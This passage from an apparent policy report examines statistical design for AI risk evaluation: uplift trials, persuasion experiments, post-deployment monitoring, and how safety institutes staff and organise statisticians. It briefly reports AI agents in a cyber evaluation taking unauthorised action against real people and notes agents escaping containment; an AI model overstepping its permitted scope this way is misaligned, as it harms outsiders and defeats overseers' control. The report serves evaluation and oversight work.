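With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance at the start. If participants could choose their group, the most capable might all pick the one with the model, and the researchers would mistake the participants' ability for the model's effect. In the biology trial, an independent statistician used public random numbers from NIST, drawn at times fixed in advance, so that outsiders could check that nobody had rigged the groups.

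Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how they perform. The people who score the work don't need to know which group it came from. Hong and colleagues had participants submit samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them.

Researchers should also publicly register their main outcome and analysis plan before they see the results. Otherwise, a team with five tasks can report whichever one came out best. If the model has no effect and the tasks are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five tests will be significant at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but still before they knew the groups, so they could not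 have chosen the change to favour either group.

Some people will drop out, and leaving them out of the analysis can distort the result. Suppose 40 of 200 people with the model succeed (20%) and 20 of 200 without it (10%). If 50 struggling members of the control group drop out and the researchers exclude them, the control group's success rate rises to 20 out of 150, or 13%, and the model's measured effect shrinks by a third. Researchers usually prevent this by analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to. Counting dropouts as failures makes sense when the question is whether people finish, although someone who left for a new job might otherwise have succeeded.

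### How many people?

The formula for comparing two models on different questions also works for two groups of people. To detect a rise in success from 10% to 20%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

or about 200 people, 400 in total. The saving from giving both models the same questions is hard to repeat with people, who learn from their first attempt at a task.

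*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, since false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. The trial would then need about 330 people per group. Avoiding false positives seems the wrong priority for an institute looking for dangers. With 200 people per group, the stricter level would cut the power to about 50%, so the trial would miss a doubling of the success rate about half the time. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes, confidence intervals and graded labels such as "suggestive", which would be more useful to a minister than only hearing whether a result was significant.

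Recruiting enough participants is harder when a trial needs rare specialists. Perhaps only 40 suitable virologists will agree to take part. With 20 in each group, the same formula gives about 14% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. The rate would have to rise to about 46% for the trial to have 80% power. Laboratory trials have similar limits because each participant needs many hours in the laboratory. The 153 people in the biology trial spent roughly 22,600 hours there in total, and 400 people would have needed about 59,000.

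Earlier laboratory studies were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with five people in each group, which found a trend in favour of AI. With groups of five, a difference is significant under the standard exact test only if one group has at least four more successes than the other.

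*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study, rejects statistical power as a goal. It concludes that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not yet need a single yes or no. That is good advice for a pilot, but a minister deciding whether to approach a developer before a release does need something close to a yes or no. *STREAM* has a more modest rule, that a report should state what a small study had enough power to show. An institute can also get more information from each specialist by setting several tasks and recording how far the specialist gets with each one.

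### Changing people's minds

Persuasion experiments can be much larger because members of the public can take part online in a few minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. AISI carried out the work with four universities and published it in *Science* (AISI, *How do AI models persuade?*).

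The models changed opinions substantially. A conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points compared with the control group. The experiments also separated the causes:

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
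| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with simply being persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Using information about the person | 0.4 points |

The study needed a large sample to detect small effects like the last one. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point shift with the usual power takes about 100 people per group, but detecting a one-point shift takes about 9,800 per group. Many people worried that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener, and a small study could not have shown how little this tailoring added.

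The claims were often inaccurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers assumed that these people had not changed their minds. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion. Whether the effects would carry over to ordinary life is less certain, because the participants were paid volunteers who talked for nine minutes on average, and people at home might leave when a chatbot starts arguing with them.

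A control group with no conversation also can't show whether a model is more persuasive than a person. That requires a human baseline, and the result depends on which people the researchers choose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with randomly chosen online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts as well as the online workers. Outperforming online workers alone would have been weak evidence that AI could replace a campaign's best speakers. The comparison with elite debaters is more informative, but it is still limited because they had to type and could not use their voices.

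### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with practical biology, using five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The treatment group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later Bayesian analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

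The results for one task, growing cells, show how much the handling of dropouts can matter. Among all participants, 69% of the treatment group and 55% of the control group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% and 63% succeeded (p = 0.025). A team that had not committed to an analysis in advance could have reported only the second comparison and announced a significant effect.

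The null result on the main outcome is weak evidence of safety because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They would have needed about 320 people per group, four times as many as they had, to detect a doubling of the control group's actual 6.6% with 80% power in a two-sided test. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a computer-based study in which 57 novices became 4.16 times as accurate with models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. An increase that large is well outside the Bayesian range for the laboratory, which suggests that the physical work held people back more than the quality of the models' answers did. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

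The trial also left out several obstacles and some possible help. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and nobody built special software to make the models easier to use. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for claims that keeps such limits in view. Applied here, it gives something like this:

In a mid-2025 study of 153 novices in the Boston area, 5.2% of those with access to leading language models completed the core tasks over eight weeks, compared with 6.6% of those with internet access alone. The data are compatible with model access causing anything from a 76% fall to a 2.6-fold rise in the completion rate. Estimating the effect for newer models or better-trained users would require new evidence.

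### When the model is out of date before the results

The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial's eight weeks, and the researchers gave participants access to them, so the trial measured a changing set of tools. A model can also change while keeping the same name. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, which could ruin a three-month study if nobody noticed.

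The interviewees proposed several remedies, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* adds estimates from benchmarks and shared forecasting tools. Each has a cost:

| Remedy | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep a fixed version available throughout the trial | Everyone uses the same model | Relevance to newer versions |
| Researchers estimate uplift from benchmark scores | An answer in days | Direct evidence about people |
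| Forecasters predict the result | An answer before the trial | Accuracy, if their assumptions are wrong |
| AI agents stand in for people in pilots | A cheap way to find faulty tasks | Realistic human mistakes |
| Researchers compare early and late users in a staggered release | Real users at low cost | Full control over who gets access, and a result before release |
| Institutes share tasks and control conditions | Faster preparation and comparable results | A close fit to each new question |

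Forecasts of the biology trial's results were inaccurate. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 12% without models and 27% with them. Both figures were too high, and the predicted gap did not appear.

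Benchmark estimates are probably the most practical remedy for an institute with a few weeks before a release, but they need regular checks against real trials. The institute could run a full trial in each dangerous field every year or two, and use benchmarks in between to decide whether a new model differs enough to need a trial sooner. A finding that a model clearly helped novices stays useful much longer than a finding of no uplift, because a stronger successor with the same safeguards probably helps them at least as much.

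### Watching models in use

Measurement after release avoids some of these problems because it follows real users of the current version. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) repeats the Society's 2024 criticism of one-off checks before release, and adds that these checks can't reflect the wider system around a model. Many models work well only on inputs that resemble their training data, so performance can fall quickly when the population or the circumstances change. The Society wants evidence of how models perform under such shifts for any high-stakes use, and continued monitoring in government.

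The argument is sound, but the Society does not explain who would do this work for general-purpose models. It still refers to priority access for the Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, although the Taskforce had ended more than two years earlier.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report that NIST published in March, describes the difficulties in more detail. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. This evidence shows what practitioners find hard, but not how often each problem occurs. Common complaints were missing baselines, a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and the cost of human review. NIST's list of open questions includes how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks.

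Sampling is the natural way to reduce the cost. User complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample because they come from unhappy people, and a workshop participant warned that pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy people too. But a random sample can miss rare events. If one conversation in 1,000 involves serious misuse, reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations have a 37% chance of finding none.

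Reviewers can improve their chances of finding misuse by using software to flag suspicious conversations and reading more of those. Suppose the software flags 1% of conversations, and reviewers read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones. If they find misuse in 40 of the flagged conversations, or 8%, then flagged misuse makes up 8% of 1%, or 0.08%, of all conversations. If they find none in the unflagged group, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.6%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about misuse that the software failed to flag, so reading more flagged conversations would hardly reduce it.

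Reading conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, and removing personal details makes it harder to tell who is using a model and why. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners often don't know this, even though the stakes differ when the user is a child or a doctor.

Anyone tracking performance over time needs a rule for when to investigate a drop. Suppose a hospital checks 400 random chatbot answers a week, and 90% are normally correct. The standard error of the weekly figure is 1.5 percentage points. If the hospital investigates whenever the figure falls below 87%, it has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the limit to 85.5% cuts that to about 7%, but if accuracy drops to 87%, the hospital will take about five weeks on average to notice. With a larger weekly sample, the hospital could set a limit that reduces both false alarms and delay, but the checks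 would cost more.

The average can fall because the mix of users has changed, even if the model has not. If the chatbot gets 95% of doctors' questions right and 80% of patients', overall accuracy drops from 90% to 85% when doctors go from two-thirds of the users to one-third. Running a fixed set of test questions every week alongside the live sample would help to distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users, as would reporting results separately for each group.

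Reporting results separately for each group requires bigger samples. A group that makes up 5% of users will supply only about 20 of the hospital's 400 weekly answers, and if 80% are correct, the standard error is 9 points. To tell 85% accuracy from 90% with the usual power, the hospital would need about 680 answers from each group, so it should sample small groups more heavily. The Royal Statistical Society wants regulators to require this kind of analysis. It cites live facial recognition as a case where people make claims about accuracy without giving error rates for different groups. AISI no longer works on bias, so regulators would be responsible for much of this. But differences between groups matter for security too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move the average person by 16 points, and people who initially disagreed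 by more than 26.

None of this monitoring works well for open-weight models, because neither the developer nor an institute can sample conversations on users' own computers. A developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Institutes therefore have good reason to prioritize open-weight models when choosing which models justify an expensive trial before release.

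## The skills an institute needs on its staff

Answering the minister's question has so far taken someone who can break into a network, someone who can fit a mixed model, and someone who can run an eight-week laboratory study with 153 novices. Few people can do even two of these jobs. In a 2024 advertisement on Jobijoba that appears to be AISI's, the institute said it expected experts in both machine learning and one of its risk subjects to be "rare", and encouraged people to apply with whichever expertise they had. So an institute has to combine people with different skills and work out which skills it can least do without.

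### The skill for each step

| Step | Skill | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what to measure | Measurement theory and psychometrics | A quiz on hacking vocabulary passes for a test of hacking |
| Working out how harm would happen | Subject knowledge | The test leaves out the stage where novices get stuck, or the answer key is wrong |
| Choosing tasks | Survey sampling | Tasks that were easy to find stand in for real attacks |
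| Setting comparisons and the number of tasks | Experimental design | A test with 200 tasks misses a five-point gap more than two-thirds of the time |
| Elicitation and building the test environment | Machine-learning engineering | Poor tools make a dangerous model look harmless |
| Running the test and storing results | Data engineering | Nobody can tell which runs the testers repeated, or with what settings |
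| Analysing the scores | Hierarchical modelling | Ten runs at one task count as ten independent results, so the interval is too narrow |
| Experiments with people | Trial methods | Dropouts, or an outcome chosen afterwards, create or hide an effect |
| Reporting | Communication | A minister reads "no successes in 60 attempts" as "the model can't do it" |

Managers can easily underestimate the need for statistical skills because statistical errors rarely stop the work. A server failure crashes the run, so somebody fixes it, but the software still prints a normal-looking score when the sample of tasks is poor.

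### What staff can learn on the job

A good engineer can probably learn the everyday statistics in a few weeks, including how to compare two models on the same questions, use a confidence interval that works for scores near 0% and calculate how many tasks a test needs. Software can help, such as evalstats, a package presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Its builders chose the default methods by testing them in simulations. It emphasises confidence intervals and the size of differences over significance tests, and it handles pass-or-fail results, continuous scores and rating scales. But no package can account for 730 tasks sharing only eight practice networks unless someone thinks to record it.

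Staff can also learn data engineering and clear writing, although people differ a lot in how well they write. Subject knowledge, such as virology, mostly takes too long to learn between two model releases.

An institute most needs specialist statisticians for work where mistakes are hard to notice and hard to fix. Trials are the clearest example, because researchers have to settle the design before they know the results, and correcting a flawed design could mean repeating eight weeks of laboratory work. A poor analysis of stored test results is less serious, because a better analyst can redo it in an afternoon.

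Hierarchical modelling is somewhere in between. The software is free and an engineer can run it, but a beginner might never notice that a badly chosen prior had doubled the upper bound. Many statisticians have never studied psychometrics, so an institute that hires only people with statistics degrees could still lack the skill in the first row of the table.

### Whom AISI hires

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a staff from leading industry and academic laboratories, with expertise in machine learning, engineering, AI safety and governance, cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences, but does not list statistics. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff have also come from the British intelligence agencies.

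AISI recruits people with statistical skills, but under job titles other than statistician. In *Research Assistant*, an advertisement from May 2026, the team that studies AI's influence on people required experience of planning human experiments and a strong knowledge of hierarchical models. Its preferred fields included psychology, data science and computer science, but not statistics. AISI has also advertised for a behavioural scientist to study AI's effects and, in *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, for someone who knows biological models.

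The team that attacks developers' safeguards recruits different people. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, from September 2026, lists experience with language models, publications at machine-learning conferences and the ability to write clean research code. It separates research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, from research engineers, who build the systems that run them. It does not list statistics among the skills, so machine-learning researchers will usually design this team's experiments.

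An institute that hires experimental psychologists instead of statisticians gains experience with participants who cheat, leave early or misread the instructions. But if nobody on a hiring panel is a statistician, the panel may struggle to judge whether a candidate has a strong knowledge of hierarchical models.

### Recruitment and pay

AISI has more freedom in hiring than most of the civil service. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas, while its other staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, then complete one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The assessments can include a take-home coding test, which suits engineers better than a statistician who has spent ten years designing clinical trials.

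Security vetting is harder to speed up. Not every job needs it, but the lower clearances usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. AISI may therefore be able to hire a foreign specialist long before that person can work on its most sensitive tests.

Most of AISI's technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary, outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology staff. At the top level, the September rates were £74,605 in base pay and £70,395 in allowance. Base pay rose between May and September, but AISI cut the allowances by the same amount, so the totals did not change. Staff gained only through their pensions, because the employer's contribution of 28.97% applies to base pay alone.

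These salaries are high for the civil service but below what AI companies pay. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from those companies, according to The New York Times. Statisticians rarely get such offers, and those choosing between AISI and a university would probably find £110,000 attractive. AISI should therefore find them easier to recruit than leading machine-learning engineers.

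They would not cost much either. A salary of £110,000, of which £61,620 is base pay, comes to about £128,000 with the employer's pension contribution added. Eight such people would cost about £1 million a year before other employment costs, or 1.5% of AISI's £66 million budget. Yet in November 2026, weeks after the Treasury had promised more money, AISI was advertising no technical jobs.

### How NIST combined two kinds of staff

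In the United States, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory produced NIST AI 800-3, the report on mixed models, which NIST announced in February. Six people wrote it, including Julia Sharp, Ryan Steed, Andrew Keller and Amanda Bergman. NIST's *Julia Sharp (Fed)* lists Sharp as a mathematical statistician and acting chief of the Statistical Engineering Division, NIST's central group of statisticians. NIST's *Ryan Steed (Assoc)* lists Steed as a member of CAISI's Applied Systems team. Keller and Bergman seem almost certain to be the Drew Keller and Stevie Bergman who signed the post on measurement science with that team, which would put them on it too.

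It is less clear which units employ the other two authors, Anita Rao and Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey. NIST's *Search Publications by* shows that both also worked on CAISI's report about monitoring AI after release, but does not list their units. Five of the authors are probably from CAISI and one from the central statistics group.

This model is attractive for a small institute because a statistician in the group can help CAISI for a few months and still have statistical colleagues to learn from. *Statistical Engineering Division*, the National Academies' review, describes a group that does its own research, consults and collaborates across NIST's fields. But a single report is weak evidence that the arrangement works, and it doesn't show whether the division also checks CAISI's tests of particular AI models.

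CAISI also recruits its own methods experts. In December 2025, NIST advertised in *Apply on USAJobs* for someone to design sound evaluations and improve benchmarks, red teaming (simulated attacks on a model) and automated scoring. The job title was IT Specialist, which might not attract an expert in measurement. The post paid $120,579 to $195,200 and was open only to US citizens. In an undated notice, NIST offered associates in its statistics division $100,000 to $110,000 for a renewable one-year term, without federal employee status.

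CAISI could not easily hire a large methods team. Its budget is still only $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the midpoint of the advertised salary range, that would cover about 63 salaries, with nothing left for computing or benefits. The centre has also lost staff. In April it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. If its methods experts also leave, NIST will still have statisticians in the older division.

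### Three ways to organise statisticians

The separate unit that the Royal Statistical Society proposed would have time for problems that a testing team can't stop to solve, such as how to measure a model's behaviour when it recognises tests. Its members could check one another's work and publish together, which would help with recruitment. But the unit could lose touch with the testers. It might spend a year on a better analysis for grouped tasks while the cyber team, with four weeks until a release, puts all 730 tasks on eight networks because nobody told the team that the number of networks mattered.

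A statistician placed in the cyber team could have argued for 20 networks when the team chose eight. That advice is far more useful before the team builds the tasks than after it has the results. But a lone statistician has nobody to catch their mistakes and easily ends up making everyone's charts. Someone who works to the team's deadline may also start hoping for the result the team wants. And if every team has its own statistician, the cyber and biology teams may calculate their margins of error differently, and a minister will compare the two without knowing.

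A small central group that reviews every plan and report can keep the methods consistent, and its members have no stake in a particular test. The main problem is workload. Suppose the group has two reviewers and each document takes one and a half person-days to review. In a normal week, four documents take six of the reviewers' ten working days. If a release brings eight documents in one week, they need twelve days, and managers will be tempted to skip the review just when the decision is most urgent. AISI also counts more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse alone, and reviewing those at a day each would take one person at least 16 weeks. The reviewers should therefore concentrate on new or changed tests.

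Reviewing reports but not plans would be a poor way to save effort, because a reviewer who first sees the eight networks in a finished report can widen the interval or hold the report back, but can't add the missing networks.

AISI's Science of Evaluations team is something between a separate unit and a review group. It develops methods and software, and also aims to be "an independent voice" on the quality of AISI's measurements by stress-testing the institute's claims and analyses. AISI's agenda does not state whether the team reviews every plan or can stop a report. Because the team is part of AISI, it can be independent of the testing teams but not of the institute.

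An institute of AISI's size could reasonably put a statistician in each team that runs many quantitative tests and have two or three others to review plans and reports. The central group should decide the pay and promotion of the statisticians in the teams, so that they can tell a team leader that a test is too small without harming their careers. A smaller institute should start with the reviewers and have them spend part of each week with the testers. Research on new methods can wait longest, because universities can do much of it.

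The Society has become more flexible. The RSS's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) suggests a dedicated statistical function within each regulator, pools of specialists shared by several regulators, and common frameworks for evaluation. In a later interview on the Society's website, its head of policy said the RSS wanted to make sure teams have the statistical skills they need, and offered to connect regulators with its members.

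### The health programme of 1993

The Royal Statistical Society cites the NHS Health Technology Assessment programme as a precedent for a separate unit. Before 1993, it says, public money paid for many medical trials, but Britain had no clear centre of expertise on how to weigh the costs and benefits they found. The Society calls the programme "a massive success" but gives no figures or examples.

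The programme mattered, but it mainly paid outside researchers, many of them at universities, to run clinical trials and review existing evidence, along with some research on methods. The closest equivalent at AISI would be a grant scheme, not a unit of statisticians inside a testing body. In 1999 the government set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) to advise the NHS on which treatments to offer. NICE used reviews that the programme had commissioned, so a good study could change what doctors prescribed, whereas nobody has a comparable duty to act on AISI's results.

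Health research can also move more slowly than AI evaluation. A trial of two hip replacements may take five years, and surgeons will probably still be using both when it ends, whereas downloadable AI models catch up with the leading closed ones in four to seven months. The NHS could run trials in its own hospitals, but AISI needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. Medical researchers can also publish their methods in enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes, while AISI can't publish a set of working break-in tasks in that detail.

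These differences weaken the case for copying the programme more than the case for research on methods. A result about one model may be out of date within a year, but a good way to analyse grouped tasks will also work on later models. Secrecy even strengthens the case for having statisticians on the staff, because outsiders can't check work that is kept secret.

### Weapons testing

American weapons testing is in some ways a closer comparison, because its testers also work with secret information, simulated enemies and very few repeats. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* summarises work by four researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit under contract to the Pentagon's operational testing office. In their example, a drone's radar must locate ships to within 250 metres. The test takes six days, spread over a month,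 and each day's weather and sea conditions affect all the measurements taken that day.

Suppose the testers take 20 measurements a day, and measurements from the same day have a correlation of 0.3. Their 120 measurements are then equivalent to only

120 ÷ [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3] ≈ 18

independent ones. Taking ten a day for 12 days would raise that to about 32 with no extra measurements. This is the same problem as putting 730 break-in tasks on eight networks, and the same type of mixed model handles it. Defence statisticians had worked out how to deal with it long before anyone tested a language model, so an institute could recruit from weapons testing as well as from AI.

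The Pentagon also has central review, through an operational testing office that Congress created in 1983 to be independent of the people who develop and buy weapons. US law has long required the office to approve the test plan for a major weapon before operational testing starts. No AI institute's reviewers have that kind of power over a developer, but a director could give them the equivalent inside the institute. Despite the office's legal authority, the Defense Secretary cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

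The main difference is that somebody set the 250-metre threshold before the test. The drone's testers know what counts as good enough, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy a radar that fails. Governments have not agreed on a threshold for most of the dangerous AI abilities, and statisticians can't choose one for them.

### Are engineers the scarcer resource?

Some people in the field would spend the money on engineers instead. They argue that poor tools can cause larger errors than statistical corrections fix. These corrections often move a result by only a few points, but a model that completes 20% of the tasks with the testers' tools might complete 60% with good ones. A careful interval around 20% would then just make the mistake look precise. AISI has a team devoted to this problem, and the team's job advertisement, AISI's *Research Scientist*, says the institute puts significant effort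 into raising models' performance so that it can have more confidence in its assessments.

Engineering failures can also hurt people outside the institute. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, its AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. The testers needed engineers to build better containment, since a hierarchical model would not have prevented this.

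This is a strong argument for hiring engineers first, but a weaker one against hiring statisticians later, because AISI already has many engineers. Another engineer might improve elicitation a little, while a team's first statistician might discover that its tests are too small to detect the changes it is looking for. Good elicitation also needs statistics, since an engineer without training in experiments could easily try 20 prompts and mistake the one that scored highest by chance for the best.

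Scarcity also affects how much a specialist costs to hire more than how much an institute needs one. Institutes may have to spend most of their recruiting effort on engineers, who can earn far more elsewhere, but that is no reason to leave posts vacant when they are cheaper and easier to fill. A new institute with ten technical posts might sensibly give six to engineers, three to subject experts and one to a statistician who sees every plan before the engineers start building.

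## Ways to bring in outside experts

A statistician who sees every plan can catch the common mistakes, but won't also be an expert in psychometrics, laboratory trials and grouped data, and may have no colleague to argue with. Outsiders can fill those gaps. An institute can ask them for comments, fund their research, hire them for a few days a month, or have them run the same test and compare answers. These routes differ most in how quickly they help and how much secret material the outsider needs to see.

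### Asking for comments

Public consultation takes few resources. CAISI gave people 60 days to comment on NIST AI 800-2, its draft guide to benchmark testing, and accepted anything from a bulleted list to a marked-up copy. It wanted to hear from people who buy AI systems as well as people who test them. But NIST said CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell how many there were or whose advice CAISI took.

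A few respondents published their comments. The Princeton University researchers who wanted NIST to measure reliability also asked that the guide require repeated runs, which the draft treats as an optional setting, and have testers report how much each task's results vary between runs. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights groups praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and hoped to see it expanded.

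It is too early to say whether the comments changed anything, because NIST still lists no final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built a guide on the draft. That guide refers readers to the Princeton study behind the comment, which is the closest thing to a visible effect, but the Network could easily have found the study on its own. Comments do sometimes influence NIST's guidance, though. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, from Tech Policy Press, reported that NIST's guidance on secure software for generative AI reflected feedback from the field and a workshop.

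NIST has run other consultations more openly than the one on NIST AI 800-2. Its request for advice on securing AI agents drew over 80 substantive comments, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), and they are all in a public docket. For an outline of a testing standard in 2025, NIST put submissions on the public record and invited organisations to hold listening sessions, which suit people who would never write a formal reply. CAISI should have done the same for NIST AI 800-2, so that commenters could correct one another. A short table of the main suggestions and CAISI's responses would also have shown commenters whether their effort was worthwhile.

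Experts also have limited time to respond to consultations. NIST sought views on a framework for designing AI tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported, and later the same year opened a 90-day consultation on uplift studies. A statistician with a teaching load might have time to answer only one of these, while a company with a policy department can answer both.

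### Paying for research

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) invited researchers to apply for grants of up to £200,000. It announced 20 winners the following April, so the round cost at most £4 million. Choosing the winners took five and a half months, about as long as open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones, and the research had not yet begun. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects in a larger scheme, the Alignment Project. The scheme's total funding, including contributions from partners, had reached £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per project.

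Grants suit problems that will outlast any one model, such as how to analyse a test with only a few practice networks. So far AISI has mainly used grants for work other than evaluation methods. The 20 grants were for making society more resilient to AI, and the 60 projects are about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. With £1 million, AISI could fund five projects on evaluation methods at the earlier maximum of £200,000 each.

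When such a grant fails, it is usually because the researcher publishes a good method that no tester uses. AISI could reduce that risk by paying the last instalment only when the method works in its own software. It has also tried paying for finished work, offering a bounty in November 2024 for new evaluations and scaffolds. A bounty can be quicker than a grant, but people submit whatever they can build, and staff have to check all of it.

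### Testing firms and borrowed staff

Specialist firms can supply skills that an institute would struggle to hire for. AISI worked with Irregular, a security company, on a study of how much computation to allow models in cyber tasks.

Singapore used firms to learn what testing is like outside the laboratory. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) describes a pilot that paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testers. The Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the pilot with its parent, which then put out a "Starter Kit" for testing for consultation. By July 2026, only a little over a year later, the guide from the Network, which involves ten governments, referred evaluators to the kit for advice on matching a test to a business's aims.

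An institute that relies on contracts can end up with a stack of reports and no new skills. A firm may also treat its tasks and prompts as trade secrets, in which case nobody can check them, so the contract should require the firm to hand over the raw results and the analysis code. (Many firms work for AI developers as well, a conflict of interest that needs separate rules.)

In hacking tests, an agent can also escape from a contractor's computers and attack real people. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that after an incident, organisations evaluating capable agents preserve the evidence, notify the government and check their containment before resuming work. These practices are voluntary, but an institute can require them in the contract.

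An institute can borrow experts through staff transfers or part-time posts. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to enable transfers of expert staff. Part-time academic posts have already helped AISI with statistics. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, has worked as a research director at AISI while keeping his university job, and he co-wrote HiBayES. Someone working two days a week at a full-time salary of £110,000 would be paid about £44,000 a year, less than a quarter of the largest grant in AISI's 2024 round.

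However, vetting can delay a secondment, and a secondee who leaves after a year may be the only person who understands the analysis code. Academics also need to publish, and someone who spends two days a week on secret work may fall behind colleagues, so the institute should offer them at least one problem they can write about.

### Levene's panel

*Evaluating artificial intelligence* (Tarran, 2023) records a debate about AI that the Royal Statistical Society held on the eve of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Mark Levene, a principal scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, proposed an interdisciplinary panel to advise the government and its regulators. He said it should be independent and inclusive, and that its membership should change over time. Levene did not object to having a safety institute, but by the end of the debate he recommended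 the panel over building institutes.

The panel makes more sense as an addition to an institute. It could not replace one, because people who meet a few times a year can't build the 730 break-in tasks needed. The most important dangers may change from persuasion to hacking to biology within a few years, and new members can keep up with them. New members are also less likely to defend a method merely because the panel approved it last time.

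Rotating a panel's members is difficult when its work is secret, because each new member must be vetted. If a member serves for two years and vetting takes six months, the panel loses a quarter of that person's term. A workable compromise is to keep a small core of vetted members for several years and add rotating specialists who see only material that needs no clearance.

Andrew Garrett, then the Society's president, complained at the same event that practitioners, "those close to the coalface", were largely missing from a debate full of academics and big technology companies. Their absence is a practical problem for an institute because someone who runs a hospital's network would notice at once that a practice network has no old, unpatched scanners on it, and a professor of statistics would not. Martin Goodson, another speaker, thought that many machine-learning graduates knew little about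 selection bias or how to run experiments. Levene's panel would therefore need people who run real systems as well as scientists from several disciplines, and it should pay them for their time, because their employers may not.

The European Union has gone further than Levene suggested. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on methods for testing general-purpose models, and can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The AI Office can use its legal powers to investigate. The panel was slow to set up, though. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission didn't adopt the panel's rules until March 2025, and it had not yet chosen any members.

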